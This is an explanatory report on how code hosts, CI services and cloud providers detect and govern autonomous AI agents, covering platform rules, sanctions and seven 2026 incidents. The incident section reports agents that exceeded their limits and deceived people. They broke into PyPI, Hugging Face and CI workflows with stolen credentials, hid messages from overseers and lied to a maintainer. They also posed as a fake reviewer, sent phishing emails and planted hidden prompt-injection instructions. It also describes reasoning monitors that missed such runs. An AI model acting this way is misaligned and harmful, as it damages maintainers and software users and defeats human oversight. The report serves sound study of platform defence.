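# How developer platforms detect and govern autonomous AI agents

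## What do autonomous agents do on developer platforms, and what can the platforms see?

Developer platforms are online services where people store, test and run software. A code host, such as GitHub or GitLab, stores software projects and lets people propose changes to them. A continuous-integration (CI) service automatically builds and tests a project's code on the provider's machines whenever the code changes. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, rents out computers by the hour or the second. These categories overlap. For example, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also runs a CI service called GitHub Actions.

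An autonomous agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and gives it instructions. Scripts were running nightly tests and updating software components on these platforms long before agents existed, but a script repeats steps that its author wrote in advance. Agents work through the same accounts and commands that human developers use, so most of what they leave behind looks like a developer's ordinary work.

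### One task, step by step

Suppose an operator tells an agent to fix a bug in a public date-handling library and then put a demo of the corrected library online.

An agent needs access to an account on the code host. At sign-up, the host records a username, an email address, the time, the network address and some technical details of the browser, but it cannot be certain whether a person or a program filled in the form. Staff could not check each case, because GitHub gained 36 million developers in 2025, roughly one new account a second (Hiller, 2026, *GitHub's 36M New Developers in 2025 Signals Open Source Growing Pains Ahead*). GitHub's rules allow machine accounts, which a human sets up and is responsible for. Many agents skip sign-up because the operator gives them an access token, a secret string that lets a program act with an account's permissions. The host's log then records the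 agent's actions under the operator's account, and its requests look much like those of any script the operator might run.

Next the agent copies the repository, which holds the project's files and the history of every change to them. The host can log the download and the network address it went to. If the repository is public, the host may not have an account name, since anyone can copy a public repository without logging in.

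The largest gap in the platform's record comes next, while the agent works on the code. The agent reads the files, sends parts of them to an AI model with its instructions, tries a fix, runs the tests, discards the fix and tries another. All of this happens on the operator's machine and the model supplier's servers. If the operator runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, it may all happen on the operator's machine. The code host receives only the resulting commits. WIPO's *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026) defines a commit as a saved version of the changes made to a project. Each commit carries the altered lines, a short message, a time, and an author's name and email address, but whoever makes the commit can type any name into the author field. When the agent uploads ("pushes") its commits, the host checks the account's credentials,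 so it knows which account sent the work but not who or what wrote it.

Some developers want to close this gap in version control itself. evisdev, a programmer's blog, argues that version control should record whether a human or an agent made each change, and the prompt behind it. At present, developers can choose whether to include this information in the commit message.

The agent now opens a pull request, a proposed change to the project that waits for a maintainer to accept or refuse it. The host stores the title, the description, the altered lines, every comment and the time of each action. It also logs the API calls, the structured requests through which programs use the service. In *The Pulse*, Gergely quotes GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, as saying that a single pull request can touch file storage, permission checks, search, notifications, background jobs and databases,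 among other systems.

One of those systems is CI. GitHub's availability report for August (2026) describes an internal service that takes in events, turns them into jobs and assigns the jobs to runners, the machines that carry them out. Each job follows instructions in a repository file, so a person or agent able to change that file can often choose what the runner executes. On its own runners, the platform can measure how long a job takes, how heavily it uses the processor and which outside addresses it contacts. Customers can also attach their own machines as runners, but on those the platform can see little more than the job's log and result.

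After the maintainer accepts the fix, the agent starts on the demonstration. It uses a key to the operator's cloud account to create a virtual machine, copies the library onto it and opens it to the internet. The cloud provider has a payment method and billing details, which the code host may never have asked for. It logs the API calls that create or change a machine, and it can measure the traffic leaving that machine and see where it goes. It does not ordinarily inspect what runs on the machine, and encryption hides the content of most network traffic. A password-guessing tool and a demonstration of a date library can therefore both look to the provider like a small virtual machine with a steady flow of encrypted traffic.

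So the code host has the content, the cloud provider has the payment and traffic data, and the model's supplier, if there is one, has the prompt. Usually no one has all of this information, and none of the logs record what the operator intended.

A platform knows most about the agents it runs for its own customers. GitHub offers an agent under its Copilot brand, and according to the same availability report, a database holds the status and results of each of that agent's tasks. When Kimi K3, one of the models available through Copilot, began to fail on 27 August, GitHub's engineers could separate requests to it from requests to other models. An operator with something to hide therefore has good reason to use an agent that the platform doesn't run.

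### How much of this there is

In April 2026 GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, posted figures that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Developers and their agents were making 275 million commits a week. At that pace they would make 14 billion in 2026, compared with 1 billion in 2025, if growth stayed linear, which Daigle did not expect. GitHub Actions ran 500 million minutes of CI a week in 2023 and 1 billion in 2025, and had already run 2.1 billion partway through the week of Daigle's post.

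The comparison of commits needs care because sources give different totals for 2025. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* gives 986 million, evidently the source of Daigle's round number. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, worked with GitHub and counted close to 5 billion. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, puts the twelve months to September 2025 at 12.9 billion. The counts probably cover different repositories, with some including private ones and others only public ones. If 12.9 billion is the right baseline, Daigle's 14 billion was a rise of about a tenth, and most of the apparent fourteenfold increase came from comparing totals that were counted differently.

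The surge that followed is much harder to explain away. Monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion by August, Fedorov wrote in GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. September's total was 7.38 billion, more than five times that of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The jump from August to September is so steep that those two counts may not be comparable either. EconoTimes also gives the main findings of Octoverse, GitHub's annual report on its own data. In the year to 30 September, the platform received 34.3 billion commits and 1.3 billion merged pull requests (those that maintainers accepted). Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September, when such requests numbered 110 million. GitHub dates the increase to around June and credits better models,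 better tools and more agents running in the cloud, but does not say which mattered most.

GitHub underestimated this growth. In October 2025 it set out to increase its capacity tenfold. Gergely quotes Fedorov as saying that by February 2026 it had to design for "a future that requires 30X today's scale". Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reported that by late October GitHub had added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage in the year. Capacity still fell short on 17 August, when a new peak in traffic brought down much of the service for 7 hours and 47 minutes.

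How much agents contribute to such failures is open to dispute. Gergely wrote in the spring that load had risen about 3.5 times over two years, and noted that GitLab and Bitbucket, presumably under similar pressure, had failed less often. Demand has clearly grown, and GitHub is building for more growth. *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) presents a design meant to let thousands of agents push to a single repository at once. GitHub is making this investment because it wants agents on its platform, so its measures against misuse have to avoid interfering with the agents it welcomes.

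### Four kinds of misuse

Unwanted contributions are the mildest kind and probably the most common. An agent sends a project pull requests or bug reports that nobody asked for and that take more effort to review than they are worth. Maintainers call the worst of these "AI slop", and Hiller reports that GitHub is also concerned about the time they take up. Such contributions need not be malicious, and they often break no rule. Agents' work can also take longer to review, since about 87% of the pull requests they start change more than one file, according to Rojas, compared with 79% of other pull requests.

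Taking compute means using a provider's machines, at the provider's expense, in ways its terms forbid, such as mining cryptocurrency or collecting free allowances through many accounts at once. Free allowances make this tempting. GitHub's free plan, for example, includes 2,000 CI minutes a month, and unlimited minutes for public repositories, according to ITWriting's *GitHub reliability and scalability*.

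In a deliberate attack, the operator tells the agent to do harm, such as planting malicious code in a popular library, stealing access tokens or breaking into other people's systems.

An agent can also exceed its instructions, doing something its operator would have objected to while carrying out a legitimate task. Suppose the agent with the date library fails to deploy because its cloud key has expired. It finds someone else's token in an old CI log and uses it to complete the deployment. The cloud provider's log now shows that the token was used from an unfamiliar address to create a machine, as it would if a thief had used it.

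These last two differ in the operator's intention, which the platform does not record. The provider should first revoke the token in either case, but intention matters a great deal for what it does next. An attacker whose account the provider closes will open another, whereas an operator who did not intend the agent's behavior will usually welcome a warning and can switch the agent off.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

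People who ask whether a platform can detect agents may want to know whether an agent did the work, whether it acted without supervision, or whether it is doing harm. The answer to one of these questions is only weak evidence about the others.

GitHub's 40% only partly answers the first question, because it covers only the agents that GitHub could detect. The true share is higher by an unknown amount. Outside counts also miss some agents' work. Star History, in *The State of Coding AI on GitHub*, counts bot accounts and warns that this misses every developer who pushes AI-written code under their own name. Amplifying, a site that tracks agents' pull requests, has exact numbers for agents that use their own bot or workflow, such as Copilot and Devin, but for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex it can only estimate from declared attribution. The share also depends heavily on which repositories are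 counted. Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, searched the 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used software packages and found that 5.32% of commits in July 2026 declared the use of AI, up from 0.48% in August 2025. That is far below GitHub's 40%, but it is a share of commits rather than pull requests and includes only AI use that people chose to disclose.

Supervision leaves even less of a trace. The code host stores the same kind of record whether a developer carefully read every line of an agent's draft before the pull request went out or the operator was asleep at the time. Activity around the clock or replies within seconds may suggest that no one is watching, but an attentive person with a fast agent can also reply within seconds, and an ordinary script can produce both patterns. A maintainer's review doesn't show whether anyone supervised the agent,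 because it comes after the agent has acted and covers only the proposed change, not the agent's other actions.

Whether activity is harmful is a separate question from whether an agent carried it out. People were stealing tokens and mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines long before agents could, and most of the 110 million pull requests that showed signs of an agent in September were presumably routine work. Treating all agent activity as harmful would therefore flag a great deal of legitimate work and miss human attackers. It would also affect people mistaken for agents. If 110 million was a little over 40% of the total, up to 165 million pull requests that month showed no sign of an agent, and a detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of them would mislabel as many as 1.6 million. A provider can stop a CI job that spends six hours mining cryptocurrency without knowing whether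 a person, a script or an agent started it, because the job breaks the provider's terms in every case.

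## What do the platforms' rules allow an agent to do?

GitHub lets an agent do almost anything its operator could do with a script, as long as a human opened the account and is responsible for it. Its rules have a section on GitHub's own AI features but no separate category for other companies' agents, which fall under provisions that seem to have been written for scripts. Those provisions take some interpretation when applied to a program that picks its own steps, and several points are left to GitHub's discretion.

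### Who answers for the agent

The GitHub terms of service that took effect on 27 April 2026 are a contract with a "User", who can be a person, a company or an organisation. The definition includes whoever "directs the use of the Account", so an agent's operator can be a User without ever logging in, but the agent itself cannot be one.

GitHub requires a human to create every account, so an agent that signs up by itself breaks the rules, however well it behaves afterwards. If the operator fills in the form, accepts the terms and then gives the agent the login, the result is a machine account, which GitHub permits, even though the agent might use it in exactly the same way. GitHub has little information for checking who created a free account, because sign-up requires only a valid email address, not a real name or payment details.

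The limit on the number of accounts probably restrains an operator more. Each person or legal entity may have one free personal account and one free machine account, which may only perform automated tasks. Several people may direct the machine account, but its owner is ultimately responsible for what it does. An operator with a hundred agents can't give each one a free account, and has to run them all through the one machine account, pay for more accounts or find another way to run them. Opening fifty free accounts to collect their free allowances breaks the rules even if a human registers each one.

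Most operators do none of this and let the agent work through their own personal account. GitHub forbids several people to share a login, but an agent isn't a person, and GitHub's API terms assume that programs will act with an account's permissions. Neither the terms nor the acceptable-use policies require operators to disclose that an agent wrote something. A developer can therefore leave an agent to open pull requests in the developer's name unattended, as long as the number and content of the requests don't break a rule. GitHub holds the developer responsible for everything the agent does under the account.

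Under that principle, if an agent uses someone else's access token, the token's owner is responsible to GitHub for what happens under the account, even though they had no part in it. The owner must also report the unauthorised use promptly. The agent's operator is responsible too, because gaining access without permission breaches GitHub's terms.

The third route is for a developer to register the agent with GitHub as an app, which repository owners install with a chosen set of permissions. The agent then acts under its own bot name. Installing an app creates no new user account, so the limits on free accounts don't seem to apply. People who reach GitHub's API through another company's product still agree to the API terms, and that company can add its own. GitHub calls a shared workspace an organisation and holds its owner responsible for actions taken on or through it. A business that installs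 a supplier's agent across its workspace is therefore responsible to GitHub for the agent's conduct, and must rely on its contract with the supplier if something goes wrong.

Under GitHub's terms, users release the company from claims arising from their disputes with one another, and agree to cover its costs if their own use of the service leads to a claim against it. A maintainer who loses a week dealing with a runaway agent may have a case against its operator, but under these terms has none against GitHub.

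### What it may do with the account

GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* ban spam, fake accounts, automated starring and following, and "excessive automated bulk activity". They allow automation that isn't excessive, but they set no numerical limit. They also ban using platform features in ways that significantly or repeatedly disrupt other people's experience. An agent that submits several hundred poor pull requests might break this rule even if its operator meant well, although a single poor pull request breaks no rule.

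GitHub's ban on "automated inauthentic activity" is harder to apply. Read narrowly, it covers programs that fake popularity or pose as a crowd. A wider reading would include an agent that answers maintainers' questions as though it were the account's named developer, which would put a great many ordinary users in breach. The narrow reading fits the policy's examples better, but GitHub decides how to interpret the ban.

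GitHub makes a similar judgement about how heavily programs use its API. It decides in its "sole discretion" what counts as abuse or excessive use, and tries to warn the user by email before cutting off access. Users may not share tokens to get round its rate limits, the caps on how many requests an account can make in a given time. An operator who runs one agent on five colleagues' tokens to get past the cap is therefore in breach.

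The CI rules are more concrete, partly because people have long abused free compute. In its terms for additional products, GitHub (2026) forbids using Actions to mine cryptocurrency, disrupt or break into other systems, resell the service, or place a burden on GitHub's servers out of proportion to the benefit to users. These rules apply even when customers use their own machines as runners. On GitHub's runners, the work must also relate to producing, testing, deploying or publishing the software project in the repository.

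An agent that runs a project's tests two hundred times while hunting for a bug meets that last condition, so GitHub could object only to the load. GitHub weighs that load against the job's benefit, so a job of little benefit may be fine if its burden is also small. An agent that uses a runner as free hosting, starting every hour to read the news or answer its operator's messages, fails the project condition even if it uses little computing power. The wording doesn't settle whether an agent that sorts incoming bug reports inside a CI job meets the condition, though many maintainers would call that part of producing the software.

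GitHub has nearly the same list for Codespaces, its service for writing code on a rented machine through a browser. It also prohibits using Codespaces to host applications for real users, so the agent with the date-handling library could test its demonstration there but would have to publish it elsewhere.

The wording matters most for security testing. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems, usually for a reward. Under the acceptable-use policies, testing within such a programme does not count as unauthorised access, so long as it affects only the organisation that gave permission. The Actions terms mention an exception only for GitHub's own programme. Access that a system's owner has invited is arguably never unauthorised, in which case the difference hardly matters. Even then, an agent probing an outside company's website from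 one of GitHub's runners would probably fail the condition that the work relate to the repository's project.

The ban on gaining unauthorised access does not mention intent. Suppose an operator sends an agent to test one company under its bug bounty programme, and the agent follows a link into a supplier's system and tries a password there. The operator is in breach, even though they did not ask the agent to do this.

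### How other services differ

GitHub owns npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, but runs it under separate terms. Researchers may publish code on GitHub that demonstrates an attack. GitHub regards npm as a place for installing and running code, not for research, so an agent might not be allowed to publish the same code there.

GitLab provides service accounts for automated work. As with GitHub's machine accounts, someone with authority over the workspace creates them, in this case an administrator or a group owner.

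Large cloud providers are more permissive about automated sign-up because they usually start with a paying customer. Amazon Web Services lets existing customers create more accounts through an API, with all charges on a central bill, and Microsoft Azure offers business customers something similar with subscriptions. An agent with the right permissions can therefore create accounts or subscriptions on these services, while GitHub requires a human to sign up. GitHub's rule makes sense because, without a paying customer, the person who accepts the terms is the only party it can hold to them.

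Both cloud providers have also long allowed customers to run penetration tests (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses) on many of their own cloud resources without asking first. Tests that flood a system with traffic need special arrangements. The permission covers only the customer's own resources, and Amazon makes customers responsible for activity under their accounts whether or not they authorised it. If an agent strays onto someone else's machine, its operator is in much the same position on either kind of platform.

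### From a stopped job to a closed account

GitHub reserves the right to monitor how people use Actions and to scan private repositories for active malware. Its mildest response to misuse of Actions is to end the job. This immediately stops the job from using computing resources, but the operator can start another a minute later. GitHub can then restrict the user's access to Actions, which leaves the code in place but prevents the user from running it on GitHub's machines.

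Disabling a repository is more serious, because other people may depend on it. On 5 June 2026 GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories after attackers compromised them. Toulas (2026) reported in *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware* that the response took 105 seconds and disrupted CI pipelines. The people who ran those pipelines had done nothing wrong. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, attributed the compromise to stolen credentials that someone had forgotten to change.

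GitHub's *Appeals and other reinstatements* describes two partial measures against a whole account. GitHub can hide the account, which removes its content from public view but still lets the owner log in. It can also restrict the account, which locks the owner out but keeps the shared code available. GitHub says it prefers the narrowest measure that deals with the violation. Hiding suits an agent that has posted something harmful, and restriction suits one that is pestering maintainers.

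Suspending an account without removing its infected repositories can leave malware available. Ionut-Cristian Florescu, a Romanian developer who maintains several open-source projects, was caught in the same malware campaign as Microsoft. According to Florescu, GitHub suspended the account but left the infected repositories online. On the third day, people could still download the malware, Florescu was locked out and couldn't remove it, and GitHub support had replied once.

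Termination is the last step. GitHub may close any account "with or without cause, with or without notice". It deletes the account's profile and repositories within 90 days, but not the account's contributions to other people's repositories. Maintainers who accepted changes from a malicious agent have to find and remove them themselves.

How fast this happens seems to depend on who notices. Orchid (2026), in *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware*, describes reporting two repositories that copied other people's projects and added a link to a malicious archive. After two weeks Orchid had received no answer, and GitHub removed the repositories about a month later. Orchid then used a script to search for the same pattern and found some 10,000 more.

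### Reasons and appeals

Under GitHub's appeal policy, users who have lost an account can seek reinstatement if they accept that they broke a rule, fix the problem and promise to comply in future. If they dispute that they broke a rule, they can appeal instead. The operator of an agent that ran out of control would normally seek reinstatement, while a person whom GitHub had mistaken for a bot would appeal.

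GitHub accepts appeals for six months after a decision. A human always decides the appeal, and if that reviewer also made the original decision and is inclined to uphold it, a second staff member reviews the case independently. GitHub promises a final answer to every legitimate appeal but sets no deadline, so a maintainer's users could keep downloading malware while an appeal is pending.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online intermediaries, limits GitHub's right to act without cause or notice. A hosting service that removes content or suspends an account must generally give the user its reasons. The explanation must include the facts the service relied on, the law or contract term it applied, whether automated tools helped detect the problem or make the decision, and how to contest the outcome. The law makes an exception to this requirement for deceptive commercial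 content in high volume, so a platform does not have to give reasons to the operator of a spam bot.

Online platforms, meaning hosts that spread their users' content to the public, have further duties unless they are small companies. They must accept complaints for free for at least six months and may not decide them by automation alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. GitHub's appeal process fits these requirements closely. A cloud provider that only rents out machines is generally a hosting service but not an online platform, so it must give the customer reasons but doesn't have to offer this kind of appeal.

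Published figures give little indication of how often GitHub gets such decisions wrong. The front page of GitHub's *Transparency Center* lists 8,829 hidden accounts, 182 restricted accounts and 30,371 disabled projects, probably for 2024, though it doesn't state the period. It also lists 456 copyright complaints about tools that bypass access controls. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* gives 645 for 2025, a rise of 41%.

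If the 2024 figure is right, GitHub hid about 24 accounts a day, which is tiny for a service of its size. But GitHub's abuse reporting excludes spam, phishing and malware, which presumably cover most of the agent misuse it acts on. GitHub's *Developer policy update* of April 2026 announced figures for all of 2025, with clearer charts of restrictions, appeals and reinstatements. Tucker (2026), in *Developer policy update*, announced another release in September.

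Even a full count of reinstatements would not give a false-positive rate. Many accounts GitHub restores belong to people who broke a rule and then removed the offending content, and some people it suspends by mistake will open a new account instead of appealing.

### The dispute over security research

Security researchers publish exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, so that others can check whether they are vulnerable and build defences. Criminals can run the same code, so it is called dual-use. In 2021 GitHub proposed a ban on exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". SecurityWeek reported that most commenters disliked the draft, and one objected that GitHub was in effect appointing itself the police. After a month of discussion, GitHub announced a revised policy explicitly permitting dual-use research in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits,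 malware, and vulnerability research* (2021).

GitHub's current policy goes further and assumes that people who post such material mean well. It bans direct support for unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as using a repository to deliver malware to victims. When attackers use a legitimate research project very widely, GitHub may restrict access to the copy they are using, normally by requiring visitors to log in. GitHub removes material only as a last resort, keeps restrictions temporary where feasible, and tries to contact the project's owner.

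In May 2026 GitHub was much stricter with a researcher known as Nightmare-Eclipse, who had been publishing exploits for unpatched flaws in Microsoft's software since early April. GitHub closed the account around 23 May. The researcher's six tools for attacking Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, were soon available on GitLab, which moved to suspend the researcher's account there on 26 May, according to Cyber Security News' *GitLab Suspends Windows Exploit Researcher Nightmare-Eclipse After GitHub Ban* (2026).

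GitHub and GitLab had serious reason to ban the researcher. Linington (2026) reported in *Nightmare Eclipse banned from GitHub and GitLab, vows July 14 attack* that analysts at the security company Barracuda Networks had already seen the exploits in confirmed break-ins. The researcher was also promising more. But Microsoft owns GitHub, so a subsidiary was silencing a critic of its parent's products. GitLab, which Microsoft doesn't own, came to a similar decision within days. That makes it less likely that GitHub acted to protect Microsoft, but doesn't rule it out.

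GitHub's choice of sanction is harder to defend than its decision to act. Its exploit policy allows it to put the six tools behind a login, or to remove them if that failed. The policy doesn't cover closing the researcher's whole account, so GitHub would need to rely on another rule or its general right to terminate accounts.

GitHub will have to make these judgements more often, because agents can write exploits much faster than people can. It advises researchers to label harmful code with a disclaimer and to give a contact address for complaints. An agent working for a criminal can add both in seconds, so GitHub would learn little from them about the operator's purpose.

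## What happened when agents misused developer platforms, and who noticed?

Seven cases from 2026 have enough public detail to compare. In four, agents worked uninvited on projects, using accounts whose operators are mostly still unidentified. In the other three, an AI company or a government institute was testing how well models could hack, and the agents reached real systems.

### Three accounts in February

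Over two weeks in early February, an AI agent used the GitHub account "Kai Gritun" to send 103 pull requests to 95 repositories, about seven a day. The account looked like a keen new developer's, and its profile did not disclose the agent. Maintainers accepted some of the changes, including a few to widely used JavaScript tools.

Nolan Lawson, who maintains an open-source database and works for the security company Socket, received an email offering help from a sender that called itself an autonomous AI agent. The email led Socket to investigate the account and publish what it found. The changes that maintainers had accepted from the account seemed to be genuine improvements. The operator, whom Socket did not identify, was also offering paid help with setting up agents, so the most likely motive was advertising. Socket worried more about how the method could be used in future, because maintainers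 trust accounts with a record of accepted work and an agent can build such a record in days. GitHub had little basis for acting, since its terms do not require anyone to disclose an agent.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes the second account, crabby-rathbun, which sent a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the pull request, which was plainly AI-generated. The account's profile also displayed a string of crab and lobster emoji, the mascots of OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents. The agent, which went by "MJ Rathbun", responded to the closure with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

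Shambaugh took this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him calling it a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild". One of Schneier's readers, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The operator later told Shambaugh anonymously that they had given the agent little direction and had not read the post before it went up. If that is true, the agent exceeded its instructions, but an operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to say the same. The incident harmed Shambaugh's reputation but did not affect matplotlib's code.

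The third account, hackerbot-claw, attacked projects' CI workflows, the files that define what a runner does. From 21 to 28 February, it looked for workflows with a well-known mistake that lets a stranger's pull request run code with the project's permissions. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent built on an Anthropic model. The operator has not come forward, so that description is the main evidence that an agent carried out the attacks, rather than a person with a script.

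StepSecurity, a company that protects CI systems, documented seven targets, including projects belonging to Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. It counted at least four projects in which the attacker's code ran. The attacker reportedly took a token that could change the repository from two of them, but only one, the security scanner Trivy, lost control of its repository. The attacker deleted Trivy's past releases, made its repository private and published a tampered code editor extension under its name. At another target, the project's own AI reviewer detected that the pull request had rewritten its instructions and did not follow the new ones. Outside researchers raised the alarm after about a week, and GitHub removed the attacker's account.

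### Fifty days in Fedora's bug tracker

Fedora is a version of the Linux operating system, and its developers track bugs in a database called Bugzilla. On 27 May Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance, wrote to a contributor named Nathan Giovannini on Fedora's public mailing lists. An agent appeared to be acting through Giovannini's account, with results that Williamson called "kind of erratic". The account had assigned itself dozens of bugs that it had no power to resolve, and had closed others too early or with comments that merely restated the original report.

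The agent had also acted outside Bugzilla, using a GitHub account to submit a supposed fix to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) reports that the change preserved a start-up option that seemed unrelated to the bug. A maintainer objected, and the agent replied with justifications that, in Williamson's words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

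Williamson traced the first suspicious change to 7 April, 50 days before his message, though the regular activity began only on 12 May. The way the agent replied to reviewers helps to explain the delay. Martin Kolman of the Anaconda team wrote that reviewers had spent a lot of time on what looked like an eager new contributor, who never ignored a question and whose replies were a bit weird but still plausible. It reminded Kolman of the attack on xz, a compression tool used across Linux. The attacker spent years earning the maintainer's trust before planting a backdoor, which was discovered in 2024. Kolman thought an agent preparing such an attack might look very similar.

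After Williamson raised the matter, Kevin Fenzi quickly removed the account's group privileges, which had let it reassign and close bugs. The Anaconda team reversed the bad change by the next day, but then found that two of the agent's pull requests had already been released in version 45.5, as Kolman told Fedora's developers. Williamson said he would report two GitHub accounts. One was soon disabled, while the other was still active when *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* appeared in June. When the first account was disabled, GitHub replaced its name with the placeholder "ghost" wherever it had commented, which made it hard to trace what else the agent had done.

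It is still unclear who operated the agent. Someone replying from Giovannini's address said that his credentials had been stolen. Williamson noticed that the GitHub account named in the reply was an hour old, and that the emails did not read like Giovannini's earlier ones. He thought that the story might be true, that Giovannini might have been running the agent himself, or that an attacker might still control the email address. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* accepts that the credentials were stolen and argues that Fedora's AI policy, which holds the human contributor accountable, therefore could not be applied. Williamson found nothing that looked "outright *malicious*", so the known harm was two unwanted changes in a release and a lot of lost time.

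### A malicious package on PyPI

The next case came to light through the operator's own records. Anthropic had given its model Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise built by an outside partner. In this kind of security test, the model must retrieve a secret, the "flag", from a target machine. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

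According to Anthropic (2026), Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's sign-up checks slowed the model down because it needed an email address, and getting one required a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found an email provider that PyPI accepted, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a real security company's database.

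Anthropic found the run later by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a test. It disclosed this incident and two others on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

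In July Anthropic said Mythos 5 seemed to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. It later decided this explanation was too generous. Its researchers restarted the model from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown single pieces of the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

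The model's argument that everything was simulated also misled a new monitor Anthropic was testing, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact and missed the PyPI run. The filters on Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the run, as would a new system that watches actions live. But all of these safeguards belong to the model's developer, while PyPI had only a new account, an acceptable email address and an upload.

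### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into it to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into pieces of software. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

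OpenAI had isolated most of the agents from each other and from the internet, but gave them access to an internal service for installing software packages. The agents found ways to use this service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. On 10 July one agent shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that had been exposed online. By the next day agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. Some agents objected that this was unauthorised, and a few refused to take part. One paused for that reason but continued after another agent posted "GO".

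Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, apparently without knowing who was behind it. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July because of unusual credential use on its internal package service. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* adds that a different model, from the company's Astra family, was breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure that day. OpenAI stopped the tests, connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, at least four days after Hugging Face learned of it, and said so publicly on 21 July.

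OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the package service, and the security team unintentionally wiped the messages when it rebuilt the service. The leaders of that response did not realise the agents had been communicating, and by 8 July the agents had started communicating again. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

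The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Most of them already had the correct flag but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

The best documented of the seven cases involves the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what AI models can do before they reach the public. From 25 to 28 July, its agents took actions against real people, including lying to a maintainer.

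AISI ran seven models for a total of 122 attempts to compare two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it deliberately gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. The agents therefore did not need to escape from anything to get online. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally stop a model from helping with an attack.

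In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent had tried to solve the challenge within the rules and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the simulated network sometimes contacted GitHub (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It searched GitHub for the software the machine might be downloading and settled on myNetwork, a real project whose developers had no connection with AISI. The agent wrongly reasoned that if it planted malicious code in the project, the machine would install it. It opened GitHub accounts, routing its traffic through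 anonymity services to get past the sign-up checks, and sent the project a pull request that contained malware.

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malicious code in the agent's pull request and warned the maintainer in the public discussion. The agent altered the code to look harmless, said that the malicious part was left over from private testing, and kept asking the maintainer to accept the change. It then used a second account it had created to pose as a myNetwork user who had independently reviewed the code and found it helpful.

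This nearly worked on Demir, who did not realise that he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help him evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer rejected and closed the pull request for security reasons. Meanwhile, the agent had also sent phishing emails to the maintainer and another developer, and posted a bug report with hidden instructions meant for the maintainer's AI coding assistant, but none of these attempts succeeded.

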